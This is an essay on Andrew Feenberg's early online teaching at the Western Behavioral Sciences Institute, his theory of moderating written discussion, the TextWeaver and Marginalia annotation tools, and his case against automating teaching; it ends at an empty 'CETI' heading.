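# Andrew Feenberg on Online Education and the Automation of Teaching

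## The online school of 1982: how it was taught and what went wrong

Andrew Feenberg is a philosopher of technology who studied under the critical theorist Herbert Marcuse and later became a professor of communication at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Much of his work is about how social choices shape the design of machines. He also has practical experience that is unusual in his field. In the 1980s he taught in one of the earliest online schools, at the Western Behavioral Sciences Institute (WBSI), a small research institute in La Jolla, California, and helped train the school's other teachers. From the late 1990s he argued against using computer networks to replace teachers, drawing on what he had seen in La Jolla.

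Before that school opened, studying at a distance mostly meant studying alone. Cohen (1985) recalled in *College Credit Online* that correspondence schools had been sending lessons through the mail for about a century. A student read the printed material, posted back the exercises and waited. Students could study anywhere and at any hour, but Hiltz (1986) pointed out in *The Virtual Classroom* that they lacked steady contact with one another and prompt answers from the teacher. Computers had not solved this problem. At the start of the 1980s they served education mainly through "computer-assisted instruction", in which a program presents some material, tests the student on it and moves on. *The Automatic Student and the Robot Professor* (Hamilton, 2008), a doctoral thesis that Feenberg supervised, describes how the founders of the first online courses defined their work against this model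 because they wanted the computer to connect people with one another.

The school taught through computer conferencing, which is group discussion by typed messages stored on a central computer. In the system that *Computer conferencing and the Humanities* (Feenberg, 1987) describes, organisers set up a private group, usually of no more than 50 people, to discuss a topic. Members typed messages at home or in the office and sent them over a telephone line to the central computer, which filed them where the whole group could read them. Conferencing was asynchronous, meaning that members read and replied when they chose, so a single conversation could last for weeks or months. Electronic mail was asynchronous too, but it carried messages from one person to another. A conference gave everyone the same file to read and add to, so distance students could take part in discussions with classmates.

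### The School of Management and Strategic Studies

WBSI had made its name in the 1960s with encounter groups, in which people tried to speak frankly about their feelings. Its president, Richard Farson, began planning an online school in late 1981, and the School of Management and Strategic Studies opened in January 1982. It was meant for senior executives who could not leave their jobs for long. According to *Dick Farson of Esalen and WBSI warms to computers*, a June 1983 report in the San Diego Reader, Farson believed that business schools gave such people training that was too narrow and analytical. He wanted them to study history, values and the social setting of their decisions, so the teachers included anthropologists, philosophers and a climatologist. The topics ranged from nuclear weapons to nineteenth-century industrialism.

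The programme lasted two years and cost nearly $25,000. The fullest first-hand account, Feenberg's *Building a Global Network* (1993), describes four six-month sessions, each made up of month-long courses on related themes. Every session began with a week in La Jolla (ten days, according to Hamilton), where the students met their teachers and learned to use the computer. They did the rest from home by modem. The school awarded no degree and gave no grades.

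The equipment was a serious obstacle. Dennis Hayes, a modem manufacturer and one of the students, donated modems that ran at 300 baud, or about thirty characters a second. A page of 2,000 characters took more than a minute to arrive. The modems connected the students to the Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES), an experimental conferencing network at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT). The instructions for signing on filled a full page, and the basic commands filled many more.

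Feenberg remembers the computers as modified Apple IIe's with 48K of memory. That cannot be right for the first term, because Apple only began selling the IIe in 1983, with 64K. The 48K figure fits the earlier Apple II Plus, which could have been used to go online, since Apple II History's *Telecommunications* dates the first Hayes modem for the Apple II to 1979. Most likely the school began with the II Plus and later switched to the IIe, and Feenberg confuses the two.

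### The first term

The first class had eight students according to Feenberg's 1993 account and seven according to his 2008 account. They included a Los Angeles city councilman, a director of Venezuela's national oil company and the presidents of several small technology firms. Teachers and staff outnumbered students at the opening seminar.

The main problems began after everyone had gone home. Some teachers posted what were in effect written lectures. Hamilton, who worked partly from saved transcripts of conferences of the period, describes one attempt that began with a series of long messages and ended with questions and problems for the students, few of whom took them up. Feenberg found such lectures interesting to read, but they silenced the class.

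Other teachers took the opposite approach, assuming that interest in the subject would carry the discussion, as it did among hobbyists on other networks. One assigned a reading, posted some questions under an introduction that was little more than "Greetings! Here we go!", and waited. This worked even worse. The students did not understand the terse questions, and Feenberg concluded that it takes much more nerve to admit confusion in writing than face to face. A classroom teacher can see puzzled looks and try again, but online, days passed while teacher and students wondered what was going on. Feenberg later called the resulting unease "communication anxiety" and developed a theory to explain it.

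Feenberg got the silent students to answer by writing more himself. Two consultants, Peter and Trudy Johnson-Lenz, encouraged him to experiment with how a course opened. He wrote introductions several screens long that laid down explicit rules for the discussion, then posed problems and asked questions, illustrating them with specific examples.

Length alone cannot explain the difference, since the failed lectures were also long. The new openings made clear what kind of occasion people had joined and what would count as a contribution, and the examples gave them something definite to respond to. Still, nobody tested the new style against the old under the same conditions. By then the students had also had weeks of practice with the machines, and that alone may have made some of them talk more freely.

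The teachers then worked out a routine modelled on a college seminar. The moderator, the person (usually the teacher) who opens an online discussion, sets its rules and keeps it going, began by inviting everyone to post an easy introduction. After that, the moderator posted a comment every few days and took responsibility for any message that nobody else had answered. Occasionally he or she wrote a "weaving comment", which summarised the discussion and connected its main points. Messages ran to a page or two at most, and a month's course usually produced 100 to 200 of them, or roughly five to ten each working day. One student who could sign on only occasionally could not keep up with the backlog, so the moderator limited the conference to five days a week. The class worked better after that, even though the limit took away some of the freedom to write at any time, which was the medium's main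 selling point.

WBSI could have forced people to write. Hiltz, who ran research on online classes at NJIT, suggested software that would pressure participants to behave in certain ways. One version stopped students from reading new messages until they had contributed something of substance. WBSI rejected this as too close to computer-assisted instruction. NJIT used a milder form in its own seminars, where, Murphy (1984) reports in *Telecommunications Talk*, a student saw the others' answers to a question only after sending in his own. Connected Education, a programme at New York's New School, more conventionally graded participation and required two contributions a week. WBSI gave no grades, so this approach was no use to it. It had only the moderator's skill and the students' interest to rely on, which makes its case revealing but hard to copy.

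### Cafés, support groups and simpler software

Much of the school's life went on outside the courses. WBSI opened a general conference for suggestions, complaints and anything else that did not fit elsewhere. Other online programmes later called this kind of forum a "café". In 1985 some students started a private group for personal matters. One man had lost his job as vice president of a large firm, and the others discussed his situation for weeks. Another stayed in touch with the group until he died of cancer. A psychologist experienced in encounter groups led the group at first. He noticed that members supported one another more than people did in face-to-face groups but revealed less about themselves. He thought this was because they expected to go on knowing each other.

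Most participants stayed on as alumni and came back to La Jolla year after year. Feenberg thinks the early breakdowns helped produce this loyalty. The school had put powerful people in the position of children on their first day of class, then asked them to help rescue it.

To help new teachers avoid repeating the problems of the first term, the school set up a conference in which those who had already taught online prepared them. Feenberg led it for a time. The newcomers learned mainly by taking part in a discussion that someone else was leading. They needed this practice because hardly anyone had ever been an online student, whereas classroom teachers have spent years as students before they teach.

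The software also needed improvement. In 1983 the US Department of Commerce asked WBSI to hold a six-month online conference on productivity for fifty chief executives of large companies, who had little patience for command codes. WBSI built them a program that signed on automatically, included a word processor, and sent or fetched messages with a single key. Most of the executives managed to take part. The school then made a version for its own students, first called the "Onion" and later Passkey. It ran on the user's own machine and hid the EIES commands behind short numbered menus for reading, writing and searching. It could also handle different countries' sign-on procedures.

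WBSI also wanted Passkey to help teachers, with subject headings, replies attached to the messages they answered, and side discussions that branched off the main one, but the computers of the time lacked the power for the subject index. According to Hamilton, disagreements and disorganisation slowed the work until WBSI gave up the project at the end of the 1980s, when similar programs were already available. The Digital Equipment Corporation, which had paid for a prototype, made its own experimental version, but Feenberg judged it slow and clumsy.

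Enrolment more than doubled by the second term, and the San Diego Reader reported 26 students by mid-1983. Digital and the US Army sent new people every year. Feenberg writes that over 150 participants from 26 countries were "eventually" active. Hamilton, relying on one of WBSI's own documents, says the school had more than 150 students by 1984. That would mean nearly a sixfold increase in about eighteen months, so Feenberg's undated figure is safer. His figure also seems to include people who had finished the course and stayed on. WBSI then lost several important sources of support during a recession and closed in November 1991, and neither Feenberg nor Hamilton blames the teaching.

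### Was it the first?

Feenberg writes that "no one had ever been taught on a computer network before", but a page earlier he mentions informal experiments on PLATO, an educational computer system sold by Control Data, and a 1981 writing course on The Source, a commercial online service. PLATO students had worked through programmed lessons at networked terminals since the 1960s, so his claim is true only if "taught" means taught by a person through discussion. Even then, the writing course may be an exception.

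NJIT has the closest competing claim to being first. Hamilton notes that a few informal courses had run on EIES before WBSI's, but Murphy dates NJIT's continuing-education seminars to 1983, a year after the WBSI school opened. He also looked for a college offering degree-credit courses by computer and telephone in the spring of 1984 and found none.

Harasim (2016), in *Thirty Years Later*, claims that the course she and Dorothy Smith gave at the University of Toronto from January to April 1986 was the first credit course taught entirely online by group discussion. That claim is at least open to challenge, because Hiltz's report on the academic year 1985–86 includes wholly online courses from Connected Education, and Cohen's magazine article on college credit online came out in the autumn of 1985.

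WBSI gave no credit, so it has no part in that contest. Hamilton's description of it as the first "fully online academic programme" is slightly overstated, because its students met in person every six months. On the available evidence, it was the first extended programme, as opposed to a single course, to be taught mainly through computer conferencing. Farson claimed less, telling the San Diego Reader that WBSI had only combined other people's existing ideas.

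### What Hiltz measured

The school provides only limited evidence about teaching. Feenberg helped to run it and wrote its history. Hamilton's transcripts support Feenberg's account of the early failures, but Hamilton was his student. The classes were small, and the students were successful adults whose employers had often paid a great deal for their places. The school held no examinations, so there is no record of what anyone learned. The first term is good evidence that certain ways of opening an online discussion fail, because they failed even with students who badly wanted the school to work. It is much weaker evidence of how an ordinary nineteen-year-old would have done under the improved method.

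Hiltz went on to study ordinary undergraduates, with comparison groups. *Learning in a Virtual Classroom* (Hiltz, 1988) reports on 150 students in wholly online courses, 111 in courses that mixed online and classroom work, and 121 in traditional classes. The core of the study was a set of matched sections, in which the same teacher taught the same course once in a classroom and once on EIES, with the same textbook and examinations. The matched courses included introductory sociology and first-year statistics at Upsala College, a small liberal arts college, and computer science and a more advanced statistics course at NJIT. Hiltz could not assign students at random. They chose their own sections, so the groups may have differed from the start.

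Across five courses, exam scores and grades showed no consistent difference between the online and classroom versions. In one course, computer science, final grades were significantly higher online. In sociology and first-year statistics, many students did D or F work in both versions, and the teachers tended to feel that the online version further disadvantaged weak and poorly motivated students. Students who lacked basic skills, or who had to travel to reach a terminal, were more likely to drop out of an online course and did worse in it. On average, students rated the online classes as more convenient and the professor as easier to reach, and reported spending more time on the work.

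These results show that online discussion could compete with traditional teaching in several real courses, but not that it was equally good, because the sections were small and self-selected and a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The 1988 hypothesis was that there would be no significant difference in mastery. In *Teaching in a Virtual Classroom* (1995), Hiltz strengthened it to say that online results would be "equal or superior" and marked it as supported, citing the same five courses and a later study in which students who combined video with online discussion beat traditional sections on a common final examination.

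Results depended more on which course a student took than on whether it was online. Participation was very uneven. In the first year of the project, students posted an average of six comments to the class discussion, with a standard deviation of eight, so a few people wrote a great deal and many wrote almost nothing. In the later study, 47 percent of students in online and mixed courses agreed that they had communicated more with other students than in a traditional course, and 33 percent disagreed.

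Students who had communicated most with classmates or the teacher were the most likely to judge the online course better. This is only a correlation, since sociable students may enjoy any class more. But Hiltz concluded from it and from interviews that an online class did better than an ordinary one largely to the extent that the teacher could build a group and keep it working together, and that teachers did not learn how to do this from classroom experience alone. The WBSI teachers had drawn much the same lesson from their bad first term.

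## How written discussion works, and the software built to support it

Feenberg's explanation of the silent first classes, in his 1989 book chapter *The Written World*, starts with small signals that people hardly notice in conversation. A listener nods, smiles or murmurs "yes, go on", so the speaker knows that the words were heard and roughly how they were received. These "phatic" signals add little to the subject but keep communication open. Someone who types a message to a group gets none of them and can judge how it was received only from the replies.

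If nobody replies, the writer has to guess why. Letter writers can blame the post, but messages in a computer conference never get lost, so a long delay looks like indifference or rejection. Feenberg's odd but persuasive conclusion is that faster and more reliable delivery makes silence harder to bear. One acquaintance wrote to him of "almost begging this machine to recognise me." Anxious members withdraw, which leaves other people's messages unanswered.

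EIES, the system at WBSI, could even make a writer's worry about silence worse. Feenberg (2000) recalled in a talk to the American Association of University Professors that it had a status list with the number of the last comment each participant had read. A worried writer could therefore check whether classmates had seen a message. If they had, the writer could no longer assume they were silent because they hadn't read it.

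Feenberg drew these ideas from experience and did not measure them. He also argues that writing gives people more control over how they appear and lowers the risk of embarrassment, which is why some become rude online. In his theory, then, the same missing signals make some people timid and others reckless. Perhaps the difference depends on who is reading, since strangers on the pseudonymous French chat services he discusses had little to lose, while executives who would meet again in La Jolla had a good deal to lose.

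### What the moderator does about it

People who walk into a seminar, a party or a doctor's surgery can see at once how to behave, but people who join an online discussion cannot. Feenberg's remedy is for the moderator to choose a "communication model", a familiar situation whose roles and rules everyone knows, and announce it. Saying "This is a class" sounds redundant in a classroom, but in an online conference it may be the only way members can learn what kinds of contribution are relevant.

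After that, the moderator has to keep telling people that they are getting it right. Recognising a contribution means referring to it openly, so that its author knows it was welcome and relevant. Prompting means asking a person or the whole group for more. When something goes wrong, the moderator or anyone else should talk about the discussion itself, for example by asking what an unclear remark meant, complaining that there is too much to read, or proposing a new rule. Feenberg calls this "meta-communication". It is often awkward face to face, where a frown will do instead, but online the only unspoken sign is silence, which he describes as "both brutal and ambiguous".

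Feenberg concedes that the best way to establish the context is for the group to meet in person first, which he calls "an admission of defeat". WBSI's students had already met in La Jolla, so its later success doesn't clearly show whether a moderator's words alone can make up for the signals missing from written discussion.

Reassurance may get people to write, but Feenberg uses "absorption" to explain why they continue for weeks. He borrows the term from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used it for the way a game draws in its players. The players need not be friends or belong to a community; each move makes them want to see the next. Similarly, a good message says something and gives others a reason to respond, and participants try to avoid making the last move. A polished, complete statement is a poor message by this standard, which helps to explain why the written lectures of the first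 term stopped discussion.

Weaving is the hardest of the moderator's jobs, and an invented example shows what it involves. A class is discussing whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. Ana is in favour, because traffic makes her bus late every morning. Ben objects that his aunt drives in to clean offices at five, before the buses start, and would have to pay. Carla reports that her own city spent the money from such a charge on night buses. Dev thinks the question is badly put, since most drivers come in at the hour their employers set. All four messages are sensible, but none of them really answers another. The teacher then writes:

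"Ana and Ben disagree about the charge, but both are worried about people with poor bus service. Carla's night buses would help Ben's aunt if they were running before the charge began. Dev has noticed that the rest of us assumed the driver should pay. If the city instead charged employers according to the hours they set, would Ben still object, and would Ana's bus be on time?"

The comment acknowledges each student by name, points out some agreement beneath the quarrel and ends with a question that nobody has answered. It also imposes a pattern that none of the students had in mind. Dev might say that he meant something else, and he can point to his own words because the messages are saved. Still, whoever writes the summary has a good deal of influence over what the group thinks it has said. Feenberg is aware of this and describes weaving as taking command of the discussion "from above".

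### How a group knows that it has understood

Feenberg later developed the theory with Cindy Xin, an educational researcher whose doctoral thesis supplied much of it. Xin and Feenberg (2006), in *Pedagogy in Cyberspace*, distinguish four layers of an online discussion: the reasoning about the subject, the shared assumptions that make the reasoning possible, the motives that come from the exchange itself, and the leadership that holds the other layers together. Their largest addition to the 1989 account is the second layer, which they call "common ground".

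They start from Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer's model of conversation, in which a remark counts as a contribution only once the others have shown that they understood it. Clark and Schaefer rank five ways of showing this face to face, roughly from weakest to strongest: continuing to pay attention, saying something relevant next, nodding, demonstrating what one took the speaker to mean, and repeating the speaker's words.

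The ranking does not hold online. Participants cannot see whether others are paying attention, and a relevant next remark may arrive two days later and look like a new topic. Repeating someone's words does not show understanding, because a computer can copy them. The only unambiguous evidence is restating the idea in one's own words or applying it correctly to a new case. This is slow, but Xin and Feenberg think it is useful in a class. A student who restates a classmate's point has had to think about it, at least if the student and not an AI system wrote the post.

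In Xin and Feenberg's model, a discussion moves through three phases. People first try out the topic and find out which words they can use without being misunderstood. In the long middle phase, the "multi-logue", they argue, correct misunderstandings and take up concepts that the teacher introduces. In the last phase, the "common-logue", they bring the results together, though they need not agree. Xin and Feenberg say that in the humanities it can be enough for students to grasp the terms of a controversy rigorously.

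The article lists ten moderating functions for the teacher, including setting an agenda, assessing students and delegating some of the moderating to them. Xin and Feenberg therefore object to the slogan that a teacher should be "a guide on the side". The discussion turns into a lecture if the teacher supplies too much content, but with too little the students ramble and never meet the discipline they came to learn. Both of WBSI's early failures fit this description quite well. However, the article presents no new data, and Xin and Feenberg say that the model still needs testing.

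### Why the software has to fit the group

A moderator's work also depends on the software. In 1989 Feenberg complained that designers treated conferencing like the telephone, as one device for everybody, when it was more like a building, whose rooms have to suit the people who meet in them. For example, he noted that almost all educational conferences were in non-mathematical subjects, which may have been because the systems of the time handled mathematical symbols badly, rather than because the medium suits only qualitative discussion.

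Feenberg mainly contrasts group-centred systems with topic-centred ones. EIES was group-centred, so a stable set of people shared one discussion, and its subject could drift. Participate, a rival program, was topic-centred, and members sometimes had to branch off into a new conference when a new issue came up. Feenberg thought that branching might be essential for a large team of specialists tracking many projects, while a group that valued the discussion for its own sake might do better on a system like EIES.

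Feenberg's proposal *The "TextWeaver" Active Reading Hypertext for Computer Conferencing*, which he first circulated in the mid-1980s and revised in 2000, describes drawbacks of both types of conference. In a group-centred conference, members have to read through material that does not interest them and later struggle to find anything. In a topic-centred one, they may be unable to comment on two related subjects at once, and the group can break up.

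He thought the dilemma arose because people need freedom to wander while they are talking but want a well-ordered archive once they have finished, perhaps with 20 or 30 subject headings for a single conference. Giving each heading its own conference from the start would overwhelm everyone. Feenberg's solution was to leave the conversation loose and let readers index it for themselves as they read. He called this "active reading", and it became the central idea of a program named TextWeaver.

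### TextWeaver

By 2000, when Feenberg presented the idea for TextWeaver to the professors' association, web-based course software such as Blackboard and WebCT had spread through universities. It was good at displaying a syllabus or background reading, but he said its discussion forums were in many ways more primitive than EIES had been nearly 20 years earlier. He wanted TextWeaver to address two teaching problems. Teachers had little experience of online discussion and few shared guidelines, so they often used forums very badly. Even teachers who knew what to do faced technical obstacles. At WBSI, preparing a weaving comment had meant going through printouts with magic markers.

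He thought both problems needed the same solution, because most people do what their software makes easy. If a program made weaving convenient, more teachers would weave. This is plausible for a habit like quoting, which takes a few clicks, but less obvious for weaving, where the writer has to find the passages and also see how they fit together.

The US Department of Education's Fund for the Improvement of Postsecondary Education gave the project a three-year grant of $632,000, according to the announcement *New Software for Online Education*. *Designing for Pedagogical Effectiveness* (Xin and Feenberg, 2002) describes the design in four areas.

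The first was reading and composing. In an ordinary forum, the reply box was small and users answered one message at a time. TextWeaver would put a reading pane and a writing pane side by side, so that a user could drag passages from several messages into one reply. Each quotation would link back to its source.

The second area, keywords and weaving, was central to the design. Existing forums relied on writers to label their own messages, which they did badly, sometimes changing the subject halfway through without changing the label. In TextWeaver, readers would do the labelling. The teacher supplied a first list of keywords, students added their own, and anyone could drop a keyword onto a passage, where it appeared as a yellow note with room for comments. Double-clicking a keyword would bring up every passage marked with it, newest first.

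The third was a "FileCabinet" that would store messages for reuse, so that a teacher could post the same opening comment for week three again the next year. Feenberg hoped this would answer the common complaint that online discussion takes too much time. Teachers would not have to retype their openings, but they would still have to write new replies each time. The fourth was working offline, which mattered to people with unreliable connections or telephone charges by the minute. They could download the new messages, read and write for hours, and send everything the next time they connected.

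Xin and Feenberg illustrate the design with an imaginary student called Julia. She downloads a batch of new messages, signs off because she is expecting a phone call, and starts to read. When a passage connects with something from an earlier day, she drops an existing keyword on it. She adds new keywords for new ideas. She drags a few passages into two draft replies and adds rough notes. When a quotation puzzles her, she clicks on it to see the original message.

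As she rereads the material, Julia notices a theme running through the week's discussion. She calls up old and new passages under several related keywords, closes one of the drafts and turns the other into a weaving comment. She saves a copy under "Paper topic", because it might become the core of an essay, and posts the comment when she next goes online. This takes a little over an hour. Julia has "plenty of time" that day, as many real students do not, and participation counts for half her grade, even though the theory puts so much weight on the pleasure of the exchange.

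The grant announcement promised a free, open-source version in 2002. Xin and Feenberg planned to compare TextWeaver classes with ordinary forum classes over several rounds of teaching, and predicted significantly better learning outcomes for the TextWeaver classes. They also proposed a sensible measure of weaving, which was to count how many earlier messages a comment drew on and how many later ones referred to it. A prototype was online by 2006, but their article that year reported no results from the comparison.

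TextWeaver was never widely used. Xin, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *From Active Reading to Active Dialogue*, explain that it was an application program, conceived just before web-based course systems displaced such programs. Its failure also bears on Feenberg's argument from convenience, because a tool that makes weaving easy is not convenient if people have to leave their usual software to use it.

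### Marginalia and its trials

Its successor, Marginalia, worked within software that people already used. Geoffrey Glass developed it as an open-source add-on for the web, and one version ran inside the discussion forum of Moodle, a widely used course system. Students could highlight a passage in a classmate's post and type a note in the margin. A 2009 workshop by Xin and Glass was titled *From "Thought Graffiti" to "Nods on the Side"*. The second phrase fits Feenberg's theory, since a margin note can be a small sign that somebody has read and understood a post.

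The software won a British Columbia award for educational technology in 2008, and SciCrunch's *Marginalia Web Annotation* records that developers also built it into a journal publishing system and a parliamentary one. So it reached users beyond its original project, unlike TextWeaver.

Xin and colleagues began from recent studies in which students engaged only shallowly in forums and did not see them as places for critical discussion. They suggested that poor moderating might be the cause, and that forum software made moderating hard. Their preliminary studies found several uses for Marginalia, some of them unexpected, and they then analysed two trial classes. They still described the claim that annotation and good moderating can improve forums as a hypothesis that needed a thorough test.

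In a later trial, Lannie Kanevsky used Marginalia in a course on gifted students at Simon Fraser University between May 2014 and April 2015. The project had a $5,000 grant and Xin was on the team, according to the university's *Online Discussions Using the Marginalia Annotation Tool*. Students worked in groups of three or four. For each assigned reading, everyone posted a short summary, four highlighted passages with reflections, and a lingering question, then used Marginalia to comment on the others' posts. In *Using the Marginalia Annotation Tool to Critically Engage Students in Online Discussions*, Kanevsky (2015) sorted the comments by their function in the conversation. The table gives the main types.

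| Type of comment | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acknowledging | 100 | 106 | 76 |
| Extending an idea | 85 | 96 | 88 |
| Personalizing | 52 | 38 | 12 |
| Questioning | 36 | 21 | 26 |
| Prompting | 6 | 3 | 28 |
| Disagreeing | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Linking | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Summarizing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All types, including others | 345 | 306 | 263 |

Acknowledging and extending made up about 60 percent of the total. This gives some support to one half of Feenberg's theory, because students were giving each other the recognition he thought written discussion lacked. One student said that support from classmates "made me feel like my opinions were valid". There is little evidence for the other half, since linking and summarizing, the moves closest to weaving, account for only 16 of the 914. This may be partly because the task asked for comments on particular passages rather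 than a synthesis, but margins are also better suited to brief reactions to single sentences than to drawing a week's discussion together.

The number of comments does not prove that students were enthusiastic, since the course required a minimum from each of them, and it does not show that they learned more. In *Going Blended with a Triple-Entry Activity*, Kanevsky, Xin and Ram (2016) asked whether students' understanding seemed to change, but they planned to judge this from the conversations and from surveys, without a test of knowledge or a comparison class doing the same work without Marginalia. They also asked whether students interacted as effectively online as they had on paper in face-to-face classes, which is useful for a teacher to know but concerns interaction rather than learning. The trials are evidence that students could use Marginalia and that some liked it, but not that it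 made them learn better.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison involves a different tool. In *Enhancing Dialogue Through the Use of Social Annotation in Online Collaborative Writing*, Jeschelnik (2023) had one section of an undergraduate communication course add hashtags to its posts in Canvas, another course system, while a second section did not. The study covered 25 students and scored their posts for dialogue, again not for learning. Jeschelnik concluded that hashtags could help, pointing in particular to a relationship between a post's dialogue score and its depth in a chain of replies. This relationship is weak evidence for hashtags, since a reply to a reply is likely to be more of a dialogue with or without them. Jeschelnik also found "tagging fatigue", which casts doubt on TextWeaver's central assumption that readers would label a discussion as readily as they underline a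 book.

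## The argument against automating teaching

Feenberg and Xin designed their software for teachers whose classes were small enough to talk to. But many of the administrators and companies that took up online education in the late 1990s wanted to use it to teach more students with fewer teachers. Their plan, as Feenberg described it in *Distance Learning* (1999), was to separate "content" from "process". A few well-paid "star" professors would supply the content, and a company would record and package it once. Software would handle the process, the daily work of dealing with students, where possible, and inexpensive tutors would handle the rest. In the cheapest version, automated exercises would replace discussion.

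An example with invented figures shows the financial appeal of automated teaching. Suppose a college spends $1,000,000 to build an automated course and $10 on each student who takes it. A teacher would cost $8,000 for each class of 20, or $400 a student. The automated course saves $390 a student, so the college recovers the $1,000,000 after about 2,565 students (1,000,000 ÷ 390).

| Students over the life of the course | Automated course, cost per student | Taught course, cost per student |
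|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | $2,010 | $400 |
| 2,565 | $400 | $400 |
| 10,000 | $110 | $400 |
| 100,000 | $20 | $400 |

The students do not all have to enrol in one year, but they must enrol before the course goes out of date. Hiring tutors at $2,000 for every 20 students would add $100 per student and raise the break-even point to about 3,450.

Feenberg's alternative cannot save money this way because it needs a qualified teacher every time the course runs, so the hundredth class costs as much as the first. A college could halve the cost per student by putting 40 students in each class instead of 20, but in *The Online Education Controversy*, a 2008 talk, Feenberg called 20 "a good maximum". He told an interviewer in *The Bursting Boiler of Digital Education* (Feenberg and Jandrić, 2015) that a forum of 30 or 40 takes a prohibitive amount of a teacher's time. In *The Technical Codes of Online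 Education* (2005), Hamilton and Feenberg concede that online teaching of this kind cannot make education much cheaper and has to be justified by its quality.

A large university could quickly reach 2,565 students in its most popular courses, and forecasters concentrated on those. Feenberg cites a 1997 white paper by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, but reports its figures differently in two 1999 essays. According to *Distance Learning*, 25 packaged courses could cover half of enrolment at community colleges and 35 percent at four-year colleges. According to *Whither Educational Technology?*, 25 courses could cover 80 percent of enrolment in core undergraduate courses. Both essays may report the white paper accurately, since core courses are only part of what students take.

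The first pair of percentages also appears in *Institutional Readiness Criteria* (Twigg, 2000), but there it describes how many students were already taking the 25 biggest courses. Carol Twigg, who ran a centre for redesigning courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, used the figures to show where a redesign would reach the most people. The forecast needed evidence that software could teach those people, and the figures don't provide it.

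Feenberg's case against the plan, put in order, is this:

1. Dialogue with a teacher is part of what education is.
2. The main motive for removing it is to cut costs and control teachers.
3. The technology does not require its removal, because the same networks can support discussion.
4. People therefore have a choice, and teachers and students should share in making it.

### Plato's complaint

Feenberg often points out that writing was the first educational technology and that Plato objected to it. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words seem intelligent, but if you question them "they go on telling you just the same thing forever." Feenberg thinks Plato was wrong about writing. People can carry on a dialogue in writing, as they did at WBSI, and a lecturer can talk for an hour without listening to anybody, so the medium alone does not determine whether there is dialogue.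 But Feenberg agrees with Plato that a student should be able to question a teacher and get a reply, which neither a scroll nor a recorded lecture allows.

Feenberg does not object to recordings or software that leave the teacher in place. In 1989 he accepted computer-assisted exercises that students then discussed with a teacher. Ten years later he compared graphics and computer exercises to textbooks, which support a class without replacing it.

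The evidence that dialogue is necessary comes largely from people who teach through dialogue. Feenberg says it seems clear that written dialogue works, "at least to those who have tried it", but most of them tried it because they already liked the idea. In Hiltz's matched courses, a teacher led both the online and the classroom versions, so the comparison doesn't show how a course without a teacher would do.

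Feenberg also argues against automation on the grounds that education is hard to measure. William Brody, then president of Johns Hopkins University, had complained that classes had not changed since 1900 except for PowerPoint, while car factories had changed beyond recognition. But Brody admitted that universities had no clear measure of productivity. Feenberg replied that Henry Ford could count cars, whereas a college that automates its courses cannot easily know what it has given up. This is a good reason for caution, but the same difficulty also makes it hard to show that a class of 20 is worth twice the price of a class of 40.

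The first step of the argument is partly a judgement about what education is for. Feenberg more or less says so when he allows that automated education is possible "at the price of a redefinition of education itself." He thinks children become adults partly through contact with other people, and that a society that dropped this contact from its schools would end up with a different idea of adulthood. I know of no experiment that could settle this, and someone who only wants to pass an accounting course may reasonably not care.

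### Cost and control

To explain the motive for automating teaching, Feenberg cites Andrew Ure, a Scottish writer who explained the factory system in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835). Ure wrote that the more skilful a workman is, "the more self-willed and intractable he is apt to become". He concluded that manufacturers should use machinery until workers needed to contribute only "vigilance and dexterity". This is deskilling, the division of skilled work so that machines and cheaper, less skilled workers can do it. Professors are also expensive and self-willed, and Feenberg thinks the split between content and process would deskill them as the power loom deskilled weavers.

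Colleges had already begun this shift without computers. By Feenberg's figures, the number of full-time faculty in the United States grew by about half between 1970 and 1995, while part-time faculty grew two and a half times. He saw the plans to automate teaching as the next stage.

A course created for bad motives can still be good, though, and the motives were not all bad. Twigg wanted lower costs partly so that students and taxpayers would pay less. California State University expected about 100,000 more students by 2008, and New York had cut its support per student at the state university by more than a third in eleven years. Twigg also focused on large introductory lectures, where students hardly speak to the professor anyway. Thirty colleges and universities later redesigned big introductory courses along these lines. All thirty cut their teaching costs, and 22 reported better learning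 and retention. These results show that a college can sometimes save money on teaching without making it worse, a possibility Feenberg barely allows for in his essays of the period. They do not vindicate education without teachers, because the colleges had handed over only some of the teachers' work.

Feenberg's preference for small classes also raises the question of who gets into them. He objects that under Brody's plan the richest universities would keep personal contact with professors while everyone else got videos and automated tests. This is a fair objection to raise with a government deciding what to fund, and he answers that politicians should be realistic about what higher education costs. The objection is less useful to someone who can spend $20 but not $400. For that person the alternative to an automated course may be no course, and WBSI, an expensive school for executives, is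 not a model for reaching such students.

### Why the network does not decide

Feenberg argues that online education does not have to be a kind of automated correspondence course, as it would if computers could only store and deliver information. He relies on underdetermination, the thesis that technical reasons alone do not decide which of several workable designs is adopted. For instance, engineers could build both electric and petrol cars, and petrol cars became standard partly for non-technical reasons. Once a design is standard, people forget the alternatives and take its purpose for granted.

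Feenberg calls the social values and interests built into a standard design its "technical code". Hamilton and Feenberg use computer-assisted instruction and computer conferencing to show how two codes can lead to different machines. Computer-assisted instruction replaces the teacher with a program, while conferencing uses the computer as a classroom where people still teach. They call WBSI an "existence proof" that the second kind of system can work. It does show that such a system is possible, but not that a public university could pay for one.

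Feenberg took his terms for this choice from Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard business professor. Her *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) distinguished automating, which replaces skilled workers, from "informating", which uses computers to extend what they can do. Computers are good at handling large amounts of data but worse than people at dealing with surprises. A language teacher might let a program mark the grammar exercises, see which mistakes half the class had made, and spend the next discussion on those. Feenberg found it ironic that universities were adopting deskilling long after management writers had turned against it. But informating will not lower the $400 unless it lets the same teacher take more students, which Feenberg does not want.

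By 2008 Feenberg had widened the contrast into two models of education, the factory and the city. The factory model trains people for particular functions, standardises the product and keeps costs under central control. In a city, strangers meet and find out what they can do by arguing and experimenting. He wants education to resemble the city. The comparison is rather loaded, since hardly anyone would choose the factory as he describes it, and real cities depend on much standardised machinery. Still, it explains why he thinks more than professors' jobs is at stake.

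### CETI

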